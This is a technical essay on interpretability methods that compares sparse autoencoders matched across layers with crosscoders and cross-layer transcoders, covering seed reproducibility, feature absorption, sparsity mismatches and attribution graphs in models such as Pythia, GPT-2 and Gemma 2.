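Two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random starts receive identical activation vectors, so no feature can appear or disappear between them. Any unmatched latent therefore comes from SAE training. Paulo and Belrose ran this comparison on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents per dictionary and the same text in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and by decoder gave it the same partner, both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionaries had 131,000 latents. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Unmatched latents can still be easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations that had no close match in a second SAE.

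The same-layer match rate sets a ceiling for matches between layers. Call it $s$, and let $p$ be the share of features that really persist from one layer to the next. If persistence has nothing to do with how reproducible a feature is, the match rate we observe between the layers is about

$$m \approx p\,s .$$

With $s = 0.42$, a layer that changed nothing would seem to lose 58% of its features. An observed match rate of 30% would mean 0.30/0.42, or 71%, of features persist.

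That correction is probably too large, because reproducible latents also seem to persist more often. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent of one SAE had a close decoder match in the others. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were near that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. In a separate comparison across layers, the stable latents were much more likely than the unstable ones to have a match in the next layer. If only reproducible features persisted, the observed 30% would need no correction, so the true share in the example is between 30% and 71%.

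More chains survive because some latents reappear more reliably than others. If every latent had a 75% chance of reappearing in each new dictionary, only 18% would appear in six in a row. The stable latents alone raise that share to at least 38%.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable share in GPT-2 falls with depth, from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. Balcells and colleagues found more turnover in GPT-2's later layers, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain that trend, although the two studies used different types of SAE. For Gemma Scope, the ceiling is hard to measure because all its dictionaries share one seed.

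Latents that are unstable individually may still form a stable group. Most of the unstable latents in GPT-2 were rare and responded to fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Each seldom reappeared, but together their decoder vectors occupied much the same region of the space in every run, with fewer effective dimensions than the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered much of the plane but learned different directions within it, so each of these latents reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Between layers, such a group could persist while every member seemed to disappear. Comparing the spaces that two small groups of latents span would reveal this, but comparing whole dictionaries would not, because their decoder vectors normally span the entire residual stream.

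### More reproducible dictionaries

The ceiling depends heavily on the type of SAE. These figures from Gerasimov and colleagues are for layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents.

| Type of SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activation penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
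| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |

Balcells and colleagues used dictionaries of the first type, so their results should be less vulnerable to chance variation in training. But a correlation of 0.95 is probably a stricter test than a cosine of 0.7, and it seems to be unknown how often features in two dictionaries trained on the same layer would match at that cut-off.

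Training on more data makes dictionaries agree more, up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. By Paulo and Belrose's standard, 2% of latents matched that reference SAE after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference by then, so good reconstruction doesn't show that two dictionaries are ready to compare. Two of the three matched pairs printed in the paper have the same latent number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs shared a random start, so independent runs might agree even less. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

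They had more success pooling the latents of several SAEs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents, though the extra training made some latents less reproducible again. Matching pooled dictionaries from neighbouring layers would show how much turnover remains once most of the seed effect is gone.

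Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, instead penalised large weights during training. On Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that met the strict standard across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty killed about 90% of the latents, so the number that met the standard rose much less than the percentages suggest. At an L0 of 40, it was about 600 (35% of the 1,699 survivors), compared with at most 330 of the original 16,384. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller ordinary dictionary would learn much the same latents. But a smaller dictionary may have no latent for many real features, which is a drawback for tracking them.

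### Splitting and absorption

Two dictionaries can both represent a feature and still divide it differently. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports separate latents for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L" in one Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 0. If the next layer's dictionary had a single latent for both, a graph would show a merger that never happened in the model.

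Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a specific feature always appears with a general one, as the word "short" always appears with the property of starting with S. A dictionary can have the "short" latent write both directions and leave the "starts with S" latent off. This reconstructs the activation as well as using both latents would, with a lower L0, so training favours it.

Chanin and colleagues found this case in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. The main latent for words starting with S is active on most such words but not on "short". The decoder vector of the "short" latent has about a fifth of the main latent's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction, but the "short" latent's activation is about five times as large, so it writes a similar amount along that direction. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but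 had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from its decoder vector.

In their artificial data, a general feature $g$ is present in 25% of inputs, and a specific feature $c$ is present in 5%, always together with $g$. The SAE learns one latent that writes $g$ but is active only on the 20% of inputs that have $g$ without $c$, and another that writes $g + c$. To see how this affects matching, suppose layer 4's dictionary has these two latents, layer 3's dictionary has a clean latent for each feature, and the model changes neither feature between the two layers.

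| Latent | Decoder cosine between layers | Correlation between layers |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1 | 0.87 |
| Specific | 0.71 | 1 |

The general feature seems to disappear when the correlation cut-off is 0.95, and the specific one seems to disappear when the cosine cut-off is 0.75. Using both measures would recover both features here.

The general latent's necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is 0.8, because the later latent is active on a subset of the tokens that activate the earlier one. Real specialisation with depth produces the same pattern. To distinguish it from an effect of the dictionaries, researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the raw activation vector and doesn't depend on any dictionary. For example, the latent for "evidence" in layer 2 of GPT-2 small has a successor in layer 4 that responds mainly to evidence in court. If a probe for evidence in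 general works equally well in both layers, the model has kept the general feature. The probes give evidence of specialisation only if one that distinguishes court evidence from other kinds works much better in layer 4, which would mean the model has made that distinction more explicit.

Chanin and colleagues use a related test to detect splits. They train a probe on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and count a split when adding a latent raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. The F1 score accounts for both false alarms and misses. If several layer 4 latents together do as well as the single layer 2 latent, the layer 4 dictionary has split the feature.

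Across Gemma Scope, absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with lower L0. It didn't vary clearly with layer, so absorption alone probably wouldn't make features seem to specialise steadily with depth. However, the measurements stop at layer 17, after which attention has already copied the spelling information to another token and switching off latents at the original position has little effect.

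### Unequal sparsity

Differences in L0 between dictionaries can make features seem to appear or disappear. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Balagansky and colleagues used, the average L0 is 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. On an average token, one-to-one matching can give at most 59 of layer 2's active latents an active partner in layer 3, so at least 82 seem to disappear. From layer 3 to layer 4, at least 66 seem to appear. Both changes would show up even if the model did nothing between these layers.

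Choosing dictionaries with more even L0 values improved the matches in early layers, but Balagansky and colleagues report this improvement only for explained variance. It isn't clear whether the poor ratings of feature descriptions in those layers would have improved too.

L0 also matters even when it is the same in both layers. Balagansky and colleagues matched layers 20 and 21 at five sparsity levels. Explained variance peaked at an L0 of about 70, a peak that didn't appear in reconstructions without matching. The researchers suggest that with fewer active latents the dictionaries reconstruct too little, while with more than 100, matching them all correctly becomes harder. But the model's loss kept improving as L0 rose, so an L0 of about 70 is best only as measured by explained variance, and the result covers just one pair of layers.

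Using the same L0 at every layer can still bias the comparison. If one layer really has more features present per token, holding L0 fixed makes its dictionary leave some out or combine them. Repeating the matching at several L0 values is safer, because it shows whether the same feature still disappears at the same layer.

### What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

A dictionary never reconstructs a layer's activations perfectly, so a feature that seems to disappear might be in the reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small with latents whose necessity was below 0.4 for every latent in the next layer. On tokens where such a latent was active, they projected the next layer's reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ onto the latent's decoder vector $d$. If the next dictionary had missed the feature, $d \cdot \varepsilon$ should rise with the latent's activation. They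 saw no sign of this, and suggest that the features no longer exist in the next layer, possibly because they split or merged.

The result makes one explanation less likely, but it doesn't show that the features are gone. The next layer's stream $h$ is the sum of the reconstruction $\hat h$ and the error, so

$$d \cdot h = d \cdot \hat h + d \cdot \varepsilon .$$

If other latents in the next dictionary happen to reconstruct the old direction between them, the error term is small even though the feature persists unchanged. Measuring $d \cdot h$ as well would separate the cases:

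| Rises with the old latent's activation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| $d \cdot h$ but not $d \cdot \varepsilon$ | the direction persists, and other latents reconstruct it |
| both | the direction persists, and the dictionary misses at least part of it |
| neither | the layer has erased the feature or moved it to another direction |

The choice of latents also limits the test. Suppose an early latent is active on 100 tokens, and a broader latent in the next layer is active on the same 100 and on 400 others. The necessity is only 0.2, so the early latent could count as vanished, although its sufficiency is 1. The sample therefore probably includes features that merged into broader ones, a possibility Balcells and colleagues raise. It also differs from the sample they used for their turnover figures, which was defined by a correlation of 0.95. A smaller problem is that the paper is inconsistent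 about when a latent counts as active, giving the cut-off as 0.1% of its maximum in one place and 10% in another.

### Directions that move

If a feature's direction rotates between layers, both a cosine test and the error test will miss it. Balcells and colleagues initially tried matching features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. They dropped this method partly because the organisation of the residual stream might change with depth, either slowly or abruptly.

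The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues needs no matching because it uses a single dictionary for all layers. Its latents are active at many layers over a large sample of text, but often at only one layer for a single token. To measure this, Lawson and colleagues calculated the variance of the layer number, weighting each layer by the latent's activation there. A latent active only at layer 3 has a variance of 0, and one equally active at layers 3 and 5 has a variance of 1. The variance was about a hundred times greater over many tokens than for a single token.

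Drifting directions would produce this pattern, so Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for drift with the tuned lens, an existing method. For each layer, it learns a linear transformation plus a constant that lets the model's final output step make good predictions from that layer's activations. They transformed the activations before encoding them and reversed the transformation after decoding. On three Pythia models, this did not clearly make latents active at more layers. Replacing activations with reconstructions damaged the two smaller models' predictions less than it did without the transformation, but damaged the largest model's predictions about twice as much.

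This is evidence against drift as the main explanation, but the tuned lens aligns layers only as far as that helps predict the next token, so it may leave other features unaligned. Another explanation is the SAE's TopK rule, which allows only 32 latents to be active at each layer. A feature that stays equally strong can therefore drop out when others grow stronger.

A particular feature can be checked directly by fitting a rotation from one layer's activations to the next layer's, applying it to the feature's old decoder vector, and comparing the result with the next layer's decoder vectors. An unrestricted linear map would be riskier because it could learn to turn the direction for "Dallas" into the one for Texas, since the two occur together, and so hide a real change.

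### Checking a claimed birth or death

Before attributing an appearance or disappearance to the model, researchers should:

1. Train a second dictionary from a different seed at each layer, and set aside latents that don't reappear in their own layer.
2. Use dictionaries of the same type and width, with similar L0 and equal training data, then repeat the match at another width and L0.
3. Match by decoder vectors and by activations, and allow several partners, so that splits and mergers don't count as losses.
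4. Project the next layer's stream and its reconstruction error onto the old direction, with and without a fitted rotation.
5. Train probes for the feature on both layers' raw activations, and test them on new text.
6. Check later layers and other token positions, since a feature can return or attention can copy it elsewhere.
7. Find the update responsible. For a death, the attention or MLP block should write against the old direction when the feature is present. For a birth, a block should write the new direction, and removing its update should switch the new latent off.

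The particle-physics latent at layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B matches an MLP latent in the same layer far better than any latent in layer 6, which partly satisfies the last check. The standard Gemma Scope dictionaries for those two layers have L0 values of 70 and 69, so unequal sparsity is an unlikely cause of its appearance. But without a second seed or a probe for particle physics in layer 6, we can't rule out that the feature was already present there, divided among several latents.

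## What does a crosscoder recover that matching does not, and the reverse?

Many false appearances and disappearances of features arise because each layer has its own dictionary. A crosscoder has one dictionary for all the layers it covers, so a feature can keep the same latent from its first layer to its last without any matching. But what counts as the same feature then depends on the training objective, which has its own biases.

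### One activation and many decoder vectors

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in October 2024, in a research update that they call preliminary. The encoder has a weight matrix for every layer and adds up the results before applying a ReLU:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f + b^\ell_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

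Write $f_i$ for the activation of latent $i$, which all the layers share, and $d_i^\ell$ for its decoder vector at layer $\ell$. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert .$$

The second term is the sparsity penalty. It charges each latent its activation times the total length of its decoder vectors.

On its own, this penalty is the same whether one latent represents a feature across several layers or a separate latent represents it in each layer. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in each of five layers. One latent with five decoder vectors of length 1 gives a penalty of 5, and so do five latents with one such vector each. Sharing a latent is still useful because the dictionary has a limited size, and using one latent instead of five leaves four free to represent something else.

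Lindsey and colleagues also describe a penalty on the length of the single vector formed by joining all five vectors end to end. The penalty is then $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ for the shared latent and still 5 for the separate ones, so this version directly favors sharing. They used the neutral version because it is better for finding features specific to one layer and its loss is comparable with that of ordinary SAEs. TopK crosscoders strongly favor sharing, since a shared latent takes up one of the $K$ places, while five separate latents take up five.

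The choice of sparsity method seems to affect whether a crosscoder learns single-layer latents. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. Some ReLU crosscoders had latents that belonged almost entirely to one layer, but those trained with TopK or a joint penalty had none. A crosscoder without single-layer latents is therefore weak evidence that the model has no single-layer features.

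### Reading a life span from decoder norms

The norm (length) of a latent's decoder vector for each layer shows how much the latent contributes to reconstructing that layer. Researchers use these norms to infer where a feature begins and ends. If the norms are near zero up to layer 5, high from layer 6 to layer 11 and near zero afterwards, the feature seems to appear at layer 6 and end at layer 11. This only works if the layers are on the same scale, so Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations before training.

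They did this for an 18-layer model and plotted the norms of 50 randomly chosen latents. Most peaked at one layer and declined on either side, sometimes abruptly but often gradually, and many had substantial norms in most or all layers. The norms don't show whether a gradual rise means that several layers build the feature together, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition, or that one layer creates the feature and later ones amplify it.

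A crosscoder's decoder vectors also show how a feature's direction changes across layers, whereas decoder matching works only if that change is small. Lindsey and colleagues give three examples. One latent's direction drifted at about the same rate as its norm faded, another's stayed fairly stable wherever its norm was high, and a third latent persisted through the whole model while its direction changed quickly. Matching by decoder cosine would probably fail to match the third feature at almost every layer.

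A smaller experiment suggests one source of this drift. The researchers trained a crosscoder to read the residual stream just before an MLP block and to reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. Its latents fell into three clear groups: some wrote only to the stream before the block, some only to the MLP output, and some to both. In the last group, the two decoder directions of a latent were only weakly similar on average. MLP blocks may therefore pass on many existing features in new directions, and a feature-flow graph built from decoder cosines could wrongly show each of them as new.

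### The comparison with 18 separate SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues compared their crosscoder with 18 SAEs, one for each layer of the same model. Which approach performs better depends on what is held equal between the two.

| Held equal | Result |
|---|---|
| Total number of latents | the crosscoder had a much lower loss |
| Training compute | the crosscoder needed about twice the compute for the same loss, at large budgets |
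| Total active latents across all layers | the crosscoder reconstructed the model's activations much better |

The results for latents and compute differ because a crosscoder with $F$ latents has an encoder and a decoder for every layer. Training it takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs with $F$ latents each, which have $18F$ latents in total.

The last row is the most favourable to crosscoders, but the result depends on how one counts active latents. A feature that persists through all 18 layers counts as one active latent in the crosscoder and as 18 in the separate SAEs. If one first matched the SAEs' latents, those 18 would also count as one. Lindsey and colleagues didn't try this, so their result shows how much redundancy there is to remove, but not whether matching could remove it too.

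They also tried limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, hoping to keep most of the benefit with less compute. The loss changed roughly linearly as the window grew from one layer to all 18, so no width was an obvious compromise.

### Do the latents really span the layers?

Decoder norms describe where a latent writes, but a latent's activation depends on the encoder. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured both. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of four models, and gave each latent two scores:

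$$c^{\mathrm{norm}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert}{\max_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert}, \qquad c^{\mathrm{func}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}, \qquad S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}\left| \frac{f_i - f_i^{(-\ell)}}{f_i} \right| .$$

Here $f_i^{(-\ell)}$ is the latent's activation when the input from layer $\ell$ is replaced with zeros, so $S_i^\ell$ is the average relative change in activation from masking that layer. The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator. Both scores, which Demou and colleagues call norm coherence and functional coherence, range from 1, when only one layer counts, to the number of layers, when all of them count equally.

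Take a latent in a crosscoder over four layers, on a token where its activation is 10.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.6 / 1.0 = 3.6 |
| Contribution to the activation | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Activation with the layer masked | 2 | 9 | 9 | 10 | |
| Relative change | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25 |

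By its norms, the latent spans nearly all four layers, yet its activation depends almost entirely on layer 1.

Real crosscoders behave much like this. On Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7 out of 8, while average functional coherence was about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to learn cross-layer features.

I think that conclusion goes further than the measurement.

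Functional coherence describes which layers the encoder reads. A feature that persists in the residual stream is available at every layer it passes through, so reading one layer is enough to detect it. In the *Gemma Scope 2* crosscoders, each latent's encoder reads a single layer and its decoder writes to that layer and later ones, so their functional coherence would be exactly 1 however long their features last.

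The norms can also overstate how long a feature lasts. A latent gets a sizeable decoder vector at any layer where its activation helps predict the stream, even if it predicts a different feature there that occurs on the same tokens. For the same reason, low functional coherence doesn't show that a feature is short-lived.

### Probing scores and a proposed remedy

Demou and colleagues also report evidence that doesn't depend on either score. For each of six classification tasks, such as identifying a text's topic or sentiment, they picked the single latent that best separated the classes and measured its F1 score on new examples. The table gives the average F1 scores in percent.

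| Model | Per-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder, no masking | fmxcoder, 5% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Standard crosscoders did much worse than SAEs on the three larger models. Their slight lead on GPT-2 small comes from one task, EuroParl, where they scored 85.0 against 67.4. On the other five tasks, SAEs averaged 65.4 and crosscoders 64.2. If half the examples in a task are positive, a latent that is active on every example scores 66.7, so an SAE average of 65 may not be a good result.

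Crosscoders also reconstructed activations less accurately than SAEs on all four models, with about twice the squared error on Gemma 2 2B. This is partly because the crosscoder has an average of 64 active latents per token to describe eight layers, while an SAE with the same settings has 64 for one layer.

The fmxcoder changes two things. It replaces the independent weights for each layer with a factorisation, the simplest form of which is

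$$E_{j i \ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_{jr}\, U_{ir}\, V_{\ell r} ,$$

where $E_{ji\ell}$ is the encoder weight from coordinate $j$ of layer $\ell$ to latent $i$. The decoder has the same form. All latents draw on the same $R$ layer patterns in $V$, so an update to a latent's weights at one layer also affects its weights at others. (The scores in the table come from a more flexible factorisation, called a tensor ring.) The other change is masking. During training, each layer's input has a small chance of being zeroed, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct that layer. A latent that relies on one layer then fails whenever the mask hits it, which favours latents that read several.

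The fmxcoder's gain in probing comes from factorisation, and its gain in functional coherence comes from masking. With factorisation alone, the probing scores were the highest in the table, but functional coherence stayed at about 2. Adding 5% masking roughly doubled coherence on Pythia-410M and lowered the probing scores by 5 to 9 points. The result without masking counts against the idea that crosscoders probe badly because their latents depend on too few layers, since the version that probes best depends on just as few. The rise in coherence is also partly a result of how the fmxcoder is trained, because the score measures the effect of the same kind of masking used in training.

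Some evidence links functional coherence to semantic content. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the latents with the highest functional coherence responded to concepts such as US states and cities or verbs of advocacy, and those with the lowest responded to digits and closing brackets. GPT-4o mini classified 3,319 of this fmxcoder's latents as semantic, compared with 405 for the standard crosscoder. But this comparison doesn't include the unmasked fmxcoder, so it can't separate the effects of masking and factorisation.

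Each main result comes from one training run, with one dictionary size and one sparsity setting. The eight layers come from the middle of each model (2 to 9 in GPT-2 small and 9 to 16 in Gemma 2 2B, counting from 0), so the study provides little evidence about features that start in the first layers or end in the last ones.

Other groups' crosscoders vary widely in quality, so a poor result for one crosscoder is weak evidence against the method. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, kept about 200 interpretable features from a crosscoder and over 3,000 from a TopK SAE, but they caution that they had no official code to work from and that their activation cut-off may not suit crosscoders. By contrast, Kaneko and colleagues found that crosscoders beat ordinary SAEs at steering in all eight of their models.

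### What each approach treats as the same feature

A crosscoder treats two directions in different layers as one feature if a single activation value works for both. This is similar to matching by activation, except that it happens during training, and it can also merge different features that are always active together. If the features for "Dallas" and Texas always are, one latent can write the Dallas direction in early layers and the Texas direction in later ones, which would look like a single feature whose direction drifts. Matching by decoder vectors could keep the two apart, but it would also split a feature whose direction really had rotated.

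A crosscoder can easily miss a feature splitting into more specific ones at a later layer. Suppose the model represents evidence in general up to layer 3, and from layer 4 onwards distinguishes evidence in court from evidence in science. Three latents could represent this: a general one that writes to the early layers and two specific ones that write to the later layers. But two latents are enough if the court latent and the science latent both write the general direction in the early layers. On a court token, the two-latent solution has one active latent and the three-latent solution has two, so TopK training favours the two-latent solution. The dictionary then makes it look as if the model distinguished court from science at every layer.

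Comparing the two latents' decoder vectors can still reveal the split, because they should be almost identical up to layer 3 and diverge at layer 4. A causal crosscoder is less likely to hide the split if each latent can write only to the layer it reads and later ones. A court latent that reads layer 4 then can't contribute to layer 3, so the crosscoder needs a general latent there. Lindsey and colleagues found that this design needed three to four times as many latents to perform as well as an unrestricted crosscoder. With separate SAEs, backward matching shows the split as two later latents with the same predecessor, if both dictionaries divide the feature as the model does.

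A TopK crosscoder puts features local to one layer at a disadvantage because all layers share one limit on the number of active features. A feature with strength 1 in a single layer reduces the total squared error by 1. A weaker feature, with strength 0.5 in each of eight layers, reduces it by $8 \times 0.25 = 2$, so the crosscoder selects the weaker feature first. With separate SAEs, each layer has its own limit, and the SAE for the local feature's layer would select the local feature first, since the weaker one reduces the error there by only 0.25.

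A shared dictionary may also reconstruct some layers poorly. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a crosscoder trained at 17 sites in a 33-million-parameter model. Replacing real activations with its reconstructions preserved over 0.9 of the model's performance in the first layer but 0.13 in the last. The dictionary had only 1,536 latents, so a larger one might do better. A feature that seems to end in such a poorly reconstructed layer may still be present in the model's activations but missing from the reconstruction.

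Crosscoders have a clear advantage when layers are far apart. A latent that writes to layers 5 and 15 connects them directly, while a chain of matches needs ten correct links. A crosscoder also learns all its layers in one training run, so random variation in training can't make a feature's latent differ between layers. That variation can still affect which features the dictionary contains, as Paulo and Belrose found for SAEs. For layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that between about 3% and 93% of the 50 most important latents reappeared with another seed, depending on the training method.

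### Cost and reuse

A crosscoder for eight layers of Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents has about 600 million weights, the same total as eight SAEs of that width. Demou and colleagues report that training an fmxcoder of this size takes about 42 hours on one H100 GPU, and a standard crosscoder takes slightly less. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training compute and storage needed for separate SAEs also grow roughly in proportion to depth. But for many open models, someone has already trained the SAEs.

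Separate dictionaries are also easier to extend. Adding a ninth layer takes one more SAE and one more match, while a crosscoder needs new weights and further training. Shi and colleagues add that a crosscoder's shared activation makes it hard to adjust a feature at one particular layer. One could add only that layer's decoder vector to the stream, but the change would not correspond to any activation the crosscoder can produce.

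Matching can help initialize a crosscoder. McDougall and colleagues at Google, who built the *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries, started their crosscoders from existing SAEs to save training time. Combining the SAEs directly gave many redundant latents, because several layers had a latent for the same concept. So they went through the layers in order, and whenever they chose a latent, they excluded the most similar latents in later layers, measured by the decoder-encoder product. This is a form of feature matching. The crosscoder's decoder vectors stayed fairly similar to their starting values through training, which suggests the matches were a reasonable first guess.

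### The missing direct comparison

No published study appears to have matched separately trained SAEs across the layers of a model and compared the matches with a crosscoder trained on the same layers. Lindsey and colleagues compared their crosscoder with unmatched SAEs. Kaneko and colleagues trained both kinds of dictionary on the same text. They scored how concentrated the links between adjacent layers were, but didn't check whether the two methods identified the same features. The survey by Barez and colleagues compares the methods only in words.

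The closest experiment, *SharedSAE* (2026), compares models instead of layers. It trains one dictionary on several language models at once. When each model's activations alone determined which latents were active, the median correlation between models for a shared latent was 0.79. For separately trained SAEs of different models, the best matches had a median correlation of 0.45. Two SAEs of the same model with different seeds reached 0.77, so much of the gap between 0.45 and 0.79 probably comes from differences between the models. Matching also found no latents common to all four models. Neighbouring layers of one model should be easier to match than different models, so matching across layers would likely do better than it did here.

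*Gemma Scope 2* includes most of what a direct test would need. Its crosscoders cover four layers of each model (7, 13, 17 and 22 in the 1B model), and its SAEs cover those layers and every layer between them, so researchers could compare direct matches with chains of matches through the layers in between. Its technical paper lists matching features across layers as an open problem and raises the question of how multi-layer dictionaries could help, but reports no such test.

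A simple test would find, for each crosscoder latent, the SAE latent in each of the four layers whose activations correlate with it most, then check whether matching links those SAE latents to one another. Some agreement is guaranteed because the released crosscoders started from SAEs with matched latents removed, so researchers should repeat the test with a crosscoder trained from a random start. The disagreements would be the most useful results. Where a crosscoder has one latent but matching finds a break, a probe trained on one layer's activations and tested on the next, with a fitted rotation in between, could help show whether the feature continued.

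## How does a cross-layer transcoder's graph differ from a feature-flow graph?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) describes what the MLP blocks add to the residual stream, whereas SAEs and crosscoders describe what the stream contains. Researchers can therefore link a CLT's latents by how they affect one another as well as by how similar they are. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs on Anthropic's 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and used them to graph how the models produced particular answers.

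### The CLT's equations

Write $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $y^\ell$ for the output of that layer's MLP block, and $a^\ell$ for the activations of the CLT latents that read there. Then

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^k .$$

The prediction $\hat y^\ell$ adds up contributions from the latents of layer $\ell$ and every earlier layer. In a four-layer model, a layer 1 latent has four decoder vectors, one for each MLP output, and a layer 3 latent has two. In the simpler per-layer transcoder, each latent writes only to its own layer.

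Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert D^\ell_i \rVert\, a^\ell_i\big),$$

where $D^\ell_i$ is the single vector formed by joining all of a latent's decoder vectors end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings.

The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million latents. When it replaced all the MLP blocks, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts, which were chosen to exclude the easiest predictions. The CLT alone is therefore too inaccurate to stand in for the model, and the graphs have to include its errors.

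### How a link is computed for one prompt

An attribution graph shows how much each active latent contributed to later latents and to the output on a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues run the prompt through the model with the CLT's predictions in place of the MLP outputs. They add the CLT's errors back as constants and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The activations then match the original run exactly, and the latents' thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left, so the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

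For a source latent $s$ and a later target $t$ at the same token, the contribution through the residual stream is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell} \cdot w_t ,$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$ and $w_t$ is the target's encoder vector. Suppose the source reads at layer 2 with an activation of 3, and its decoder vectors for layers 2 and 3 have dot products of 0.5 and 0.2 with the encoder vector of a layer 4 target. The link is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. On a prompt where the source is inactive, it is 0. The full formula also includes paths through attention heads, so a link can run from one token to a later one.

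This is the same decoder-encoder product, summed over layers and multiplied by an activation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already separated links into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't.

### Resemblance and contribution

A link in a feature-flow graph means that two latents are similar, usually because their decoder vectors have high cosine similarity. The link is the same for every prompt, including those on which neither latent is active. A link in a cross-layer transcoder's attribution graph measures how much one latent contributed to another on one prompt, and the two latents need not be similar.

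Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations replicated and extended the method in 2025. In their example from Gemma 2 2B, the prompt is about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Latents for Texas activate latents that promote the word "Austin", and other connections link Dallas directly to Austin. A flow graph would probably include none of these links, because the latents they connect represent different things.

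Attribution links can also be negative. When the research model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, basketball latents raise the score for "basketball" and lower the score for "football". The flow graphs of Laptev and colleagues keep only the most similar latents, so they cannot show suppression.

A cross-layer transcoder's graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare these graphs to execution traces. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not how it adds in general. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show why the model attended to a particular word. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended there because of the word "Aunt".

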